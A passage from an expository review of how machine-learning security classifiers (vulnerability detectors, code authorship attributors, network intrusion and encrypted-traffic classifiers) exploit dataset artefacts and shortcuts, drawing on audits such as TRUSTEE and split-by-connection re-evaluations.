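Only the sizes 32, 128 and 1,024 stand out from the base rate of 74% safe snippets. Together they occur 242 times, too rarely to explain much of a score on nearly 40,000 snippets. A network that receives INT0 instead of the number also cannot distinguish 32 from 100. The counts show that the dataset contains artefacts, but not that VulDeePecker used these particular ones.

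To find out what the network used, Arp and colleagues applied LRP to the training data and recorded the ten most relevant tokens in each snippet. The placeholder INT1 was among them in 70.8% of the snippets, the opening bracket in 61.1% and the comma in 26.0%. They concluded that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of artefacts. This is plausible, but the ranking does not correct for how common a token is, and brackets and commas occur often, which gives them more chances to rank in the top ten.

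Warnecke and colleagues found similar highlights and pointed out that they can mislead. An analyst who sees 50 and 100 highlighted in the original code may assume that the network compared the two sizes, but it never received either number.

A comparison with simpler models gives stronger evidence. Arp and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on sequences of three consecutive tokens, as well as an ensemble of automatically selected standard models. They set each model's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 2.9%.

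| Model | Parameters | Vulnerabilities found | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1.2 million | 81.8% | 182 |
| Automatically selected ensemble | 850,000 | 89.4% | 106 |
| Linear model | 66,000 | 96.3% | 37 |

The linear model adds up weights for short sequences of tokens, so it cannot compare a number in the first line with one in the last. Yet it missed only about a fifth as many vulnerabilities as the network. A classifier can therefore do very well on this benchmark without making the comparison that defines a buffer overflow.

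The same idea works as a general test for shortcuts. Researchers give a simple model only information that should not be enough for the task. If the model still scores well, the data contain a shortcut, and researchers have found it without having to interpret attributions. The test does not prove that a more complex model uses the same shortcut. It can also miss shortcuts that are too complicated for the simple model to learn.

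### Functions without their context

Most later detectors classify one function at a time. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) found this approach in 88% of 81 papers from leading conferences and journals, and questioned whether a function can be classified without seeing the code that calls it. For example, a function that divides by one of its arguments will crash if that argument is zero, but this may never happen if every caller checks the value first.

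Two researchers spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions labelled "vulnerable", 100 each from the datasets BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. They could confirm only 151 of the labels (39, 47 and 65, respectively). The datasets label a function vulnerable if a security patch changed it. For 105 of the 146 wrong labels, the patch fixed a vulnerability elsewhere and changed the labelled function for another reason, such as to pass an additional argument.

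For all 151 confirmed cases, the researchers needed information from outside the function, usually about another function or the possible values of an argument. They also managed to invent a reasonable program in which the function would be vulnerable for 82 of 90 functions labeled "safe".

Risse and colleagues then trained a gradient boosting classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, using only the number of times each word occurs in a function. The table compares its F1 with the best published result. The third column gives the F1 from flagging every function as vulnerable. If p is the share of functions that are vulnerable, this has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p).

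| Dataset | Share vulnerable | Flag every function | Word counts | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The evidence for a shortcut is very strong for BigVul and much weaker for Devign and DiverseVul. On Devign, word counts do slightly worse than flagging every function as vulnerable, although their 63% accuracy beats the 52% from calling every function safe. On DiverseVul, word counts are almost useless, so they cannot explain the published score of 0.48.

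BigVul's labels also make the published F1 of 0.96 suspicious. If the sample of 100 is typical, a perfect detector would flag only 39% of the functions labelled "vulnerable". Even with no false alarms, its F1 would be 2 · 0.39/(1 + 0.39) = 0.56, so a model can reach 0.96 only by reproducing the labelling errors.

Risse and colleagues call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation for the good results in this field, which seems too strong. A function's code can still indicate how likely it is to be vulnerable, even if nobody can decide from the code alone whether it is. A function that never checks its arguments is probably riskier than one that does, and a classifier may legitimately use that difference. Such differences could account for part of a moderate score like the one on DiverseVul.

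### Language models as function classifiers

Newer detectors start from language models pretrained on large amounts of code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch et al., 2025) compared five of them with a classifier that receives only 23 simple measurements, such as the number of loops. The comparison used PrimeVul, a more carefully labelled dataset of 224,533 functions in which the test code is newer than the training code. The best language model, UniXcoder, had an F1 of 20.7%, against 20.3% for the classifier using the measurements and 4.4% for random guessing. Using only the number of local variables gave over 90% of the F1 achieved with all 23 measurements.

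To test whether the models depend on such properties, Weissberg and colleagues compared earlier and later versions of each function from the project's history. Changes in these properties accounted for 42% of the variance in how UniXcoder's predictions changed, but for almost none in two models with about 7 billion parameters. Weissberg and colleagues describe the dependence as causal, though a programmer's edit changes many things at once. A long function with many variables has more room for mistakes, so its size is a sensible reason to review it first, but not evidence of a particular error.

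Other tests rewrite code without changing what it does, for instance by renaming variables or adding lines that never run, so the correct classification stays the same. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that most models did worse after such rewrites. *SoK* (2025) tested six large language models and UniXcoder and found that a model's accuracy on the original code poorly predicted how well it withstood superficial changes.

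In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined rewrites with a second test in which the correct verdict does change. They trained five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones. On new data of the same kind, the models had F1 scores between 78% and 84%. When the safe examples were repaired versions of the vulnerable functions, the models flagged about 97% of the vulnerable functions and 94% to 95% of the repaired ones.

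Renaming and similar rewrites lowered F1 by only 3.9 to 7.2 points, so the models relied somewhat on names and layout but seem mainly to have recognised the kind of function in which vulnerabilities occur. Testing with rewrites alone would not have revealed this, because even if a model flagged every function as vulnerable, its F1 would not change.

Huang and colleagues also trained the models to write out their reasoning before the verdict. After this training, the rewrites lowered their scores by about one point at most, and the models flagged only 40% to 65% of the repaired functions. But they also flagged far fewer of the vulnerable ones (46% to 69%). The gap between the rates for vulnerable and repaired functions was 2 to 3 points without reasoning and 3 to 6 points with it, so the models had mostly become less likely to flag any function. The labels again come from patches, and the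 models received no surrounding code, so even a perfect detector would make mistakes on this test.

### What current models can find

Current models find vulnerabilities in large numbers. These experiments do not show otherwise, because they used small or older models to classify isolated functions. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that an OpenAI model found 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel and 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes NOVA, a Palo Alto Networks system that found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects within two months. About 92% were of kinds that automated crash testing tends to miss, such as missing permission checks.

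NOVA also demonstrated 2,776 of its findings with a working attack launched from an application that used the flawed package. A working attack is much better evidence than agreement with a label, because a model cannot produce one by exploiting a quirk of a dataset.

Strong models can still misjudge functions shown in isolation. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which promotes its own specialised model, tested six frontier models on C functions. Four of them found at least 95% of the vulnerable functions, but their precision was at most 58%, and they flagged ordinary features of C such as pointer arithmetic. The low precision may be partly due to the task itself. Risse and colleagues could imagine a dangerous context for nearly every safe function they tried, so a cautious reader without the context might flag most of them too.

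One remedy is to ask for the conditions under which a function fails. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) introduces Creed, a system that infers the developer's assumptions at each step of a function and checks whether they could be false. The evaluation counts a known vulnerability as found only if Creed's explanation matches it, so a correct guess based on a shortcut would not count. It also measures how many findings a person must read per vulnerability identified.

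A model's failure to flag a vulnerability is weak evidence that code is safe. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo ran three leading models on the same three projects. Validation reduced 446 findings to 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, and just one was found by all three.

### Who wrote the code?

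Authorship classifiers identify a programmer by habits such as layout, naming and choice of loops. Researchers often test them on Google Code Jam, a programming contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so a classifier cannot identify authors by subject matter. Arp and colleagues used 1,632 C++ files from the 2017 contest, eight from each of 204 authors.

Programming contestants work against the clock, so most of them paste a personal template of helper code into every file in case they need it, and much of it goes unused. A classifier can therefore match two files by their shared template without learning how their author solves problems. Arp and colleagues regard the unused code as an artefact because programmers outside such contests have less reason to copy it from file to file.

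Arp and colleagues tested two leading methods. Both make the final decision with a random forest, and one first derives its features with a recurrent network. Removing unused code from only the test files cut the accuracy of both methods by 48%. After they also removed it from the training files and retrained the classifiers, accuracy was only 6% below its original level for one method and 7% below for the other.

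The first result measures how much the trained classifiers depended on the templates, although part of the drop may have occurred because the cleaned files looked unlike anything in the training data. The second measures how much accuracy is lost when a classifier is trained without the templates. The small loss is encouraging because the rest of the code contained nearly enough information to identify the authors. The original classifiers made little use of that information because the templates were easier to use, and cleaning the training data was enough to change that. Retraining could not fix VulDeePecker in the same way, since its preprocessing removes the buffer sizes before the network receives the code.

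Authorship attribution may still be easier on the cleaned files than on other code. Arp and colleagues removed only unused code, so a classifier can still match helper functions that an author pasted into several files and used.

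## Network intrusion detectors and the decision trees drawn from them

An intrusion detector may classify millions of connections a day, so explanations of a few decisions show only part of what it has learned. A surrogate tree summarises the whole classifier. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced TRUSTEE, the algorithm behind the surrogate trees for malware classifiers described earlier. They used it to audit published traffic classifiers whose code and data were available. Not all of these were deep networks.

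### How TRUSTEE builds a tree

TRUSTEE needs only a dataset, usually the classifier's training data, and black-box access to the classifier. The numbers below are the recommended starting values.

1. Ask the classifier for its verdict on every example, and use these verdicts as labels.
2. Draw a random sample of 30% of the data and split it into two parts.
3. Train a decision tree on one part.
4. Compare the tree with the classifier on the other part. Add the examples the tree gets wrong to the data again, with the classifier's verdicts, so that later samples contain them more often.
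5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 50 trees, and keep the one with the highest fidelity.
6. Prune this tree to its top ten branches.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 ten times, and choose the pruned tree that agrees most often with the other nine.

Because the labels come from the classifier, the tree learns to copy its mistakes as well as its correct verdicts.

A branch is a path from the top of the tree to a classification, and gives a rule such as "if the port is 22, this is a password-guessing attack". The top branches are those that cover the most examples. An unpruned tree can have hundreds of nodes, too many for a person to read, but pruning lowers the tree's fidelity to the detector and may remove the rules for rare attacks.

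The last step guards against an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran TRUSTEE 50 times without it, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few matched the others' classifications only about 80% of the time. Trees that agree in this sense can still use different features. If large packets always go to the same port in the data, one tree can use the port and another the packet size, and the two will still classify every example the same way.

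### The trust report

TRUSTEE also produces a trust report, which contains the pruned tree and the information an analyst needs for further checks. If a few features decide most verdicts, the classifier may have learned a shortcut. The analyst can then remove the most important feature, retrain the classifier, draw a new tree from it and repeat. If accuracy hardly falls, Jacobs and colleagues consider this strong evidence of spurious correlations in the data, though it is not conclusive because genuine features can also duplicate one another.

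The report also plots the values of the features in the main branches, so a network engineer can compare them with real traffic and think of realistic attacks whose features have different values.

A single shortcut confirmed by these checks is enough to make a classifier untrustworthy. Finding no suspicious features does not rule out a problem, because the analyst may have failed to recognise them.

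### Three bytes of a VPN session

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to another server. One of the audited classifiers is a convolutional network that uses the first 784 bytes of a session to distinguish VPN traffic from other traffic. Its developers trained it on a public dataset, ISCX VPN-nonVPN, and reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. TRUSTEE produced a decision tree that used only bytes 43, 47 and 49, counting from zero, and matched the network's classification on every test case.

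Jacobs and colleagues examined the raw files to find out what these bytes meant. The first 40 bytes of each sample are metadata from the recording. In non-VPN samples, the next bytes are an Ethernet header, which contains the hardware addresses of the two machines. About 90% of the VPN samples lack this header, so their IP header begins 14 bytes earlier. The same position therefore holds different information in the two classes.

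| Byte | Most VPN samples | Non-VPN samples |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Part of the packet's length | Fourth byte of the destination's hardware address |
| 47 | Part of the position of a packet fragment | Second byte of the source's hardware address |
| 49 | Transport protocol (6 for TCP, 17 for UDP) | Fourth byte of the source's hardware address |

The tree classifies sessions by byte values that have nothing to do with whether a session uses a VPN. It first checks whether byte 49 is at most 17. This is true of nearly all VPN samples because they use TCP or UDP. Most machines that produced the other traffic happened to have a larger number in that position of their address. Two machines had 13 and 2 there instead, and the tree uses byte 43 to sort their sessions.

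Jacobs and colleagues then altered the test data to see whether the network depended on these bytes.

| Bytes altered | Average F1 of the network |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The network's F1 stayed the same after the change to three bytes, which would have made it misclassify all the VPN samples if it had followed the tree's rules. Perfect fidelity therefore does not prove that a classifier depends on the features in its surrogate tree.

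The missing header shifts everything after byte 40, which makes many bytes differ systematically between the classes. The tree uses only three of them, but the network can use many others and classify just as well without those three. Fidelity measures how closely the tree matches the network on data in which all these differences occur together, so it cannot show which of them the network uses. To find out, an analyst has to change the suspected features and check whether the network's output changes as the tree predicts.

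Jacobs and colleagues compare the final result to flipping a coin. They report an average precision of 0.753 and an average recall of 0.555, which are consistent with a network that puts almost every session into the same class. The missing header may not explain the whole decline, because the first 128 bytes also contain ordinary protocol information, and random values there create sessions unlike any in the training data. Retraining the network on correctly aligned traffic would have shown what it could learn without the artefact, but Jacobs and colleagues altered only the test data.

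### How researchers made CIC-IDS-2017

Two of the other audits concern classifiers trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen) describes how its creators produced it. They set up one network for the victims and another for the attackers, connected over the internet. Software agents trained on records of real users' behaviour generated the benign traffic. The creators ran the attacks mostly with automated tools, but also used some scripts of their own. CICFlowMeter then divided the recorded traffic into more than 2.8 million flows and calculated about 80 features for each. The creators labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between an attacker and a victim during the time window for that attack.

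This is a convenient way to produce labelled traffic, but several of the choices separate the classes for reasons unrelated to the attacks.

| Choice | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| Attackers work from a separate network | Addresses, and the number of routers a packet has crossed |
| Each attack has its own time window | Timestamps |
| A tool runs with few variations | Packet sizes and durations |
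| All denial-of-service attacks target one web page | The size of the server's response |
| Simulated users visit only a few services | Destination ports |

The dataset also contains errors. A TCP connection ends only when both sides have sent a closing signal, but CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first one. The few packets that followed became a separate flow with the same label as the original. Engelen and colleagues found that these leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset. Connections were also labeled as attacks even when the attacker had sent no data.

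Engelen and colleagues reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic. Classifiers then reached the highest scores anyone had reported on this dataset, because the corrections removed errors that had partly hidden how uniform the attacks were.

LUCID is a convolutional network that detects denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a server with requests. It reads ten features from each of the first packets of a flow, so ten packets give 100 inputs. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) reports that all the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS-2017 request the same page, the web server's default one. In 97% of them, the server's response was within 1% of 11,595 bytes, and no benign flow had a response of that size.

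Flood and colleagues trained a random forest on three features: two totals of packet size and the duration of the flow. Its F1 was 0.997, the same as LUCID's. Most of its errors were failed connection attempts, and after Flood and colleagues removed these, the random forest classified every flow correctly. A perfect score from three features suggests that the problem is easy, although LUCID's score alone could suggest a hard problem that a sophisticated network has nearly solved. Flood and colleagues add that LUCID's design might still be justified on more realistic traffic.

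### Heartbleed attacks that close the connection

Heartbleed is a software flaw that lets an attacker read parts of a server's memory. The attacker sends a short message with a stated length greater than its real one, and a vulnerable server fills the rest of its reply with data from its memory.

The classifier in this audit was a random forest, not a deep network. Jacobs and colleagues trained it on CIC-IDS-2017 to distinguish 13 kinds of attack from benign traffic. The test data contained only three Heartbleed flows, so the forest's F1 of 1.0 for this attack is weak evidence. The flows were also nearly identical. According to Flood and colleagues, 72.7% of the Heartbleed flows in the dataset had exactly the same total length toward the server, and all of them did after corrections.

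Jacobs and colleagues balanced the classes by repeating examples of rare attacks in the training data. Without this step, Heartbleed would probably have disappeared from the pruned tree, since TRUSTEE keeps the branches that cover the most examples. The full tree had 899 nodes. It was pruned to three branches, and the first split, on whether the largest packet from the server exceeded about 12,000 bytes, separated all the Heartbleed flows from the rest. When the researchers removed this feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the flows almost as well, because the recorded attacks had kept the connection open between messages.

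Jacobs and colleagues then carried out 1,000 new attacks with the same tool, but closed the connection once the server had leaked data. The forest detected none of them, and its F1 score fell from 1.0 to 0.

The largest packets in the new attacks were about as big as before, so the tree's first rule would still have caught the attacks, though the forest missed them all. As in the VPN case, the tree had very high fidelity on the original data (0.99) but did not predict how the classifier would behave when the features changed independently. The size of the server's response is arguably a genuine feature of Heartbleed, because the response contains the stolen data. A detector that used the tree's rule would have been better than the forest.

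### Time-to-live values

nPrintML turns each bit in the headers of a flow's first five packets into a feature. The value is 1 or 0 if the bit is present and −1 if it is absent, which gives 4,480 features in total. An automated procedure then selects and trains a model. On CIC-IDS-2017, the resulting detector had an F1 of 0.999, and TRUSTEE's tree imitated it with a fidelity of 0.999.

The tree relied mainly on the time-to-live field. The sender sets this number, often to 64 on Linux and 128 on Windows, and each router reduces it by one. The benign traffic in the dataset came from inside the victims' network, while most attacks came from a Linux machine outside it and the distributed denial-of-service attack came from Windows.

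A short calculation shows why single bits could be enough. Suppose the attackers' packets crossed two routers.

| Sender | Value on arrival | In binary |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, inside | 64 | 01000000 |
| Windows, inside | 128 | 10000000 |
| Linux, outside | 62 | 00111110 |
| Windows, outside | 126 | 01111110 |

The third bit is 0 for both inside machines and 1 for both outside ones. Among the outside machines, the second bit separates Linux from Windows. The tree used only these two bits of the field. They reflect the location and operating system of the attacker's computer, not the attack itself.

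Deleting the field did not solve the problem, because with thousands of features and little variety in the traffic, another bit almost always happened to separate the classes. Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly removed the most prominent features and retrained the detector until only optional fields of the TCP header remained, and it still had an F1 score of 0.990.

The original detector was then tested on about 12 hours of traffic from the campus network of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Suricata, a rule-based intrusion detection system, labeled the traffic. The sample contained about 1,340 flows in each of three classes: denial-of-service attempts, port scans and traffic that triggered no alert. In a port scan, an attacker tries many ports to find out which services a machine offers.

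| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.653 | 0.806 | 0.722 |
| Denial of service | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Port scan | 0.120 | 0.143 | 0.130 |
| Average | 0.256 | 0.315 | 0.282 |

The detector classified 31.5% of the flows correctly, while labeling every flow benign would have been correct about a third of the time. Suricata's alerts are an imperfect standard, and the campus attacks may have legitimately differed from those in the benchmark, but neither seems likely to explain why the detector found no denial-of-service flows.

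The detector correctly identified only a few port scans on campus. Most of the scans in nPrintML's version of the dataset consisted of a single packet, so the detector could identify a scan by the absence of a second one. Most scanners on campus sent a second packet to break off the connection, and the detector missed them.

### Kitsune and detectors that a tree cannot imitate

Kitsune is an ensemble of autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reconstruct their input. It trains on normal traffic and then gives a high anomaly score to traffic it reconstructs badly. Arp and colleagues found that counting packets was enough to detect the simulated Mirai infection in Kitsune's test data, and the decision tree TRUSTEE later drew from Kitsune also relied on packet counts. When Jacobs and colleagues spread out the infected devices' packets over time, Kitsune's scores fell into the range for benign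 traffic.

For a numerical score like Kitsune's, TRUSTEE measures fidelity by the coefficient of determination. With the detector's score f, its mean f̄ and the tree's prediction g,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \big(f(x^{(k)}) - g(x^{(k)})\big)^2}{\sum_k \big(f(x^{(k)}) - \bar{f}\big)^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect imitation, 0 means the tree does no better than always predicting the average score, and a negative value means it does worse.

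Jacobs and colleagues reported a fidelity of 0.94 for a Kitsune tree with only three branches. Kumar and Thing (2024) applied TRUSTEE to Kitsune and three other deep detectors on the same Mirai data, but were less successful (*Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*).

| Detector | Fidelity of the full tree | Fidelity with ten branches |
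|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.721 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | about 0 |
| HELAD | 0 | 0 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | about 0 |

The full tree for Kitsune had 133,377 nodes. Jacobs and colleagues had used a subset with equal numbers of benign and anomalous packets, which may partly explain their higher figure. For HorusEye and HELAD, the trees were useless as explanations.

Kumar and Thing also tested the detectors by slowing down the attacks, which does not require a tree. HorusEye's scores fell less than Kitsune's, HELAD's hardly changed, and the result for ENIDrift was unclear. An analyst can therefore test for a particular shortcut even if TRUSTEE fails, but needs some other reason to suspect it.

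### Should a detector see the destination port?

The destination port is a number that identifies the service a connection is meant for, such as 80 for websites or 22 for remote login by SSH. Most researchers remove IP addresses before training a detector, but many keep the destination port. D’hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, trained random forests on the destination port alone. On CIC-IDS-2017, with equal numbers of benign and attack flows, accuracy was 91.8%. It reached 98.4% for port scans and 99.6% for password guessing. Across ten datasets, most results were between 70% and 100%.

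Port scans are easy to recognise in such data because they spread over many ports, while the simulated users visit only a few services. This shortcut is weaker when attacks and ordinary browsing use the same port. In a related dataset of denial-of-service attacks on web servers, accuracy was only 71.6%.

A detector that used only the port would be unusable in practice, because it would have raised false alarms on 15.4% of the benign flows left over after balancing CIC-IDS-2017. But the port can also inflate the score of a more complicated model, and its developers may then credit the architecture for the improvement.

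D'hooge and colleagues recommend that researchers drop the port and that dataset creators stop publishing it. They argue that the port is useless if benign and malicious traffic are equally common on every port, and a shortcut if they are not. They acknowledge that it could help identify attacks on particular services, and Engelen and colleagues consider its use debatable. The port may also give context to other features, since a pattern that is normal for web browsing could be suspicious for remote login. The recommendation therefore seems stronger for benchmarks, where the mix of services is arbitrary, than for a detector that an organisation trains on its own traffic.

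Dropping the port is not enough. Flood and colleagues tested how well a random forest could recognise each attack from its single best feature. In CIC-IDS-2017, the F1 was at least 0.96 for nine of the twelve attack types they could measure. They saw little connection between these features and how the attacks work. For example, in the dataset's 2018 successor, the initial size of the sender's TCP window identified traffic from the denial-of-service tool Hulk almost perfectly. The 2017 dataset contains the same attack and feature, but there the feature identified no Hulk flows.

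Flood and colleagues examined seven datasets and found questionable design in all of them. They also reviewed 38 papers that used these datasets, very few of which had looked at the raw traffic. They recommend that researchers test detectors on attacks from a different class or dataset, because a random split often puts almost identical flows into both training and test data. To show how dataset creators could add variety, they generated denial-of-service traffic with 60 combinations of web page size and network speed.

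### Objections to TRUSTEE

The VPN tree splits only on whether byte 49 is at most 17. An analyst would have learned nothing from it without knowing the file format and looking at the raw samples. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that TRUSTEE does not automate the diagnosis and that an expert has to interpret the tree. This limits TRUSTEE's usefulness to bank validators or customers of a security product, who may have the tree without having the original data or knowing how it was recorded.

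A small tree may also mean that the task is easy. Jacobs and colleagues concede this, and add that such a task may not need machine learning at all. A detector of packet floods, for example, should probably count packets. Judging a detector requires knowing whether the features it uses belong to the attack and whether it still works when the attacker varies the attack. The tree can suggest which variations to test, but it can't establish either point.

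The audits' findings also may not apply to other models. In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, a 2025 editorial, TRUSTEE's developers Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues report that none of nine models from eight papers was credible, which they define as working in new settings and making decisions that people understand. They traced every failure to the training data. However, they found the papers through an informal survey and chose ones with nearly perfect scores, and models with such scores are probably more likely than others to rely on a shortcut. They also admit that decision trees cannot adequately imitate every model.

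### Attributions and impossible traffic

Attribution methods also have a problem with network data, because they run the classifier on altered inputs that may be impossible in real traffic. LIME can add random noise to each feature separately and produce a flow whose average packet is larger than its largest one. SHAP may combine the protocol of a UDP flow with flags that exist only in TCP. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients pass through inputs in which "uses TCP" is one half.

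This can change an explanation even if the classifier never encounters such inputs in use. Let a = 1 if a flow uses TCP and b = 1 if it has a certain TCP flag. The combination a = 0, b = 1 is impossible. Now consider two detectors:

$$f(a,b) = b, \qquad g(a,b) = ab$$

The functions f and g give the same score to every possible flow. But for a flow with a = b = 1 and a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values for f give all the credit to the flag, while those for g divide it equally between the flag and the protocol. The values differ only because f scores the impossible flow as 1 and g scores it as 0.

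*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) proves that this cannot happen if a method queries only valid inputs and the two models also agree on anything else it requests there, such as gradients. The paper defines valid inputs by four kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted values | A duration is not negative |
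| Order | The largest packet is at least as big as the average one |
| Dependence on the protocol | Flags that exist only in TCP are zero in other flows |
| Calculated features | The range of packet sizes equals the maximum minus the minimum |

Their version of LIME first picks a protocol and draws categorical values from real flows with that protocol. It then varies the numerical features and repairs any violations of the rules. For integrated gradients, they replace the baseline of zeros with a real flow near the detector's decision threshold. Numerical features change gradually along the path, while categories switch in one step. Some of their variants do not guarantee that every query is valid. For instance, some versions of SHAP use benign flows for comparison but do not repair invalid queries.

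El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared the ordinary and constrained methods on four datasets, including CIC-IDS-2017, with a deep network, a random forest and XGBoost. In six of the twelve comparisons for LIME, the ordinary version selected the same top features in every run. With the constrained version, the average overlap between runs was only 0.575. Perfect repeatability can therefore depend on how a method alters its inputs, so it does not show that an explanation is correct. The lower overlap does not prove that the constrained explanations are better either, since the new sampling procedure may just add more variation.

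They also measured the correlation between a feature's attribution and the effect of replacing that feature with its average value. Adding the constraints changed the sign of this correlation for LIME in five of the twelve comparisons. On the deep network, the average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07 for LIME and from 0.57 to 0.43 for integrated gradients. These drops suggest that the constraints made both methods worse, but the measure has the same defect as the methods it evaluates, since replacing a feature with its average can also create an impossible flow.

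The constrained methods agreed with one another more than the ordinary ones did, with an average rank correlation of 0.366 compared with 0.217. Some of this difference is probably because two of the constrained methods use the same kind of real flow as a baseline.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not count how often the ordinary methods query impossible inputs, and they changed the sampling, baselines and repairs together, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the protocol rules. The rules also cannot identify artefacts of data collection. A time-to-live of 62 is valid, so even if an attribution were confined to valid traffic, the analyst would still have to discover that the value reflects only where the attacker's computer was.

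## Encrypted traffic classifiers

Most of the intrusion detectors above use summaries of a connection, such as its duration. Other traffic classifiers take the raw bytes of packets as input, although encryption makes most of those bytes unreadable. Researchers have reported scores of about 98% for some of these classifiers, but much of this success came from how they divided the data into training and test sets.

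### Why classify unreadable traffic?

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts most of what a browser or app exchanges with a server. Network operators still want to know which application produced a connection, for example to give video calls priority. Security teams look for malware that hides its communication, and an eavesdropper may want to learn which websites someone visits. Older methods based on port numbers or on searching packets for known text now often fail, because many applications share ports and encryption hides the text.

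Encryption leaves some information visible, including the addresses and the size, timing and direction of each packet. A TLS connection also begins with a partly unencrypted handshake. The browser's first message usually names the website, although a newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, can hide the name.

### How ET-BERT and YaTC work

*ET-BERT* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) adapts BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, to classify encrypted traffic. It turns each pair of neighbouring bytes into a token, giving 65,536 possible tokens. During pretraining on about 30 GB of unlabelled traffic, the model learns to predict a random 15% of the tokens from the rest. It also learns to tell whether two pieces of traffic belong to the same burst, a run of packets in one direction. Developers then fine-tune the model on labelled examples. On CSTNET-TLS 1.3, a dataset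 of visits to 120 websites, Lin and colleagues reported an F1 of 97.4%, ten points above the previous best.

YaTC treats traffic as an image. It arranges the first five packets of a connection as rows, hides some patches and learns to restore them.

Both designs assume that some bytes help to predict others, as words do in a sentence. Properly encrypted bytes look random, so a byte's neighbours should not help to predict it. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that real encrypted traffic is not perfectly random, but a high score doesn't show that the model found such patterns.

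### Ten packets from one connection

Suppose a server sends ten packets of 1,000 bytes each while someone visits website A. TCP, the protocol that keeps the data in order, numbers every byte. The server picks a random starting number from about 4.3 billion possible values, and each packet's header contains the number of its first byte. A researcher then shuffles all packets in the dataset and uses 80% for training.

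| Packets | Sequence numbers | Part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2,751,000,000 to 2,751,002,000 | Training, labelled "website A" |
| 4 | 2,751,003,000 | Test |
| 5 and 6 | 2,751,004,000 and 2,751,005,000 | Training, labelled "website A" |
| 7 | 2,751,006,000 | Test |
| 8 to 10 | 2,751,007,000 to 2,751,009,000 | Training, labelled "website A" |

Packet 4's number lies between two numbers labeled "website A" in the training data. The classifier can therefore label the packet correctly from its number alone, without having learned anything about the website. When someone visits the site the next day, the server starts from a new random number, so the numbers from training no longer identify the site.

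Each packet also contains an acknowledgement number, which counts the bytes received from the browser and starts at its own random value. In a dataset of 46,000 connections, an average of about 0.2 other connections would have a sequence number within 10,000 of packet 4's by chance. If the acknowledgement number must also be this close, the expected number of matches falls to about one millionth. Together, the two counters identify the connection almost uniquely. Many packets also contain a timestamp that gives similar information.

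If a connection has m packets and a share q of all packets goes into training, the probability that a test packet has at least one companion there is

$$1 - (1-q)^{m-1}$$

With q = 0.8, this probability is 0% for a connection with one packet, 80% for two packets and more than 99.9999% for ten. Splitting by connection prevents this leak because all packets from a connection go to the same side of the split.

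### Scores after a split by connection

In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) tested five published models and their own, Pcap-Encoder, on six tasks from three datasets. The table shows the models' accuracy in recognising the 120 websites in CSTNET-TLS 1.3 from a single packet. For the last column, they froze the pretrained part of the model and trained only a small classifier on top of it, so the score indicates how useful the pretraining was.

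| Model | Random packets, fine-tuned | Split by connection, fine-tuned | Split by connection, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% | 10.9% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% | 15.5% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% | 8.8% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% | 29.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% | 1.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Leakage may not explain the whole decline. When Zhao and colleagues split the data by connection, they also cut every website's training data to the size of the smallest class. In a related test on whole connections, ET-BERT's score rose when they restored the original, unbalanced proportions.

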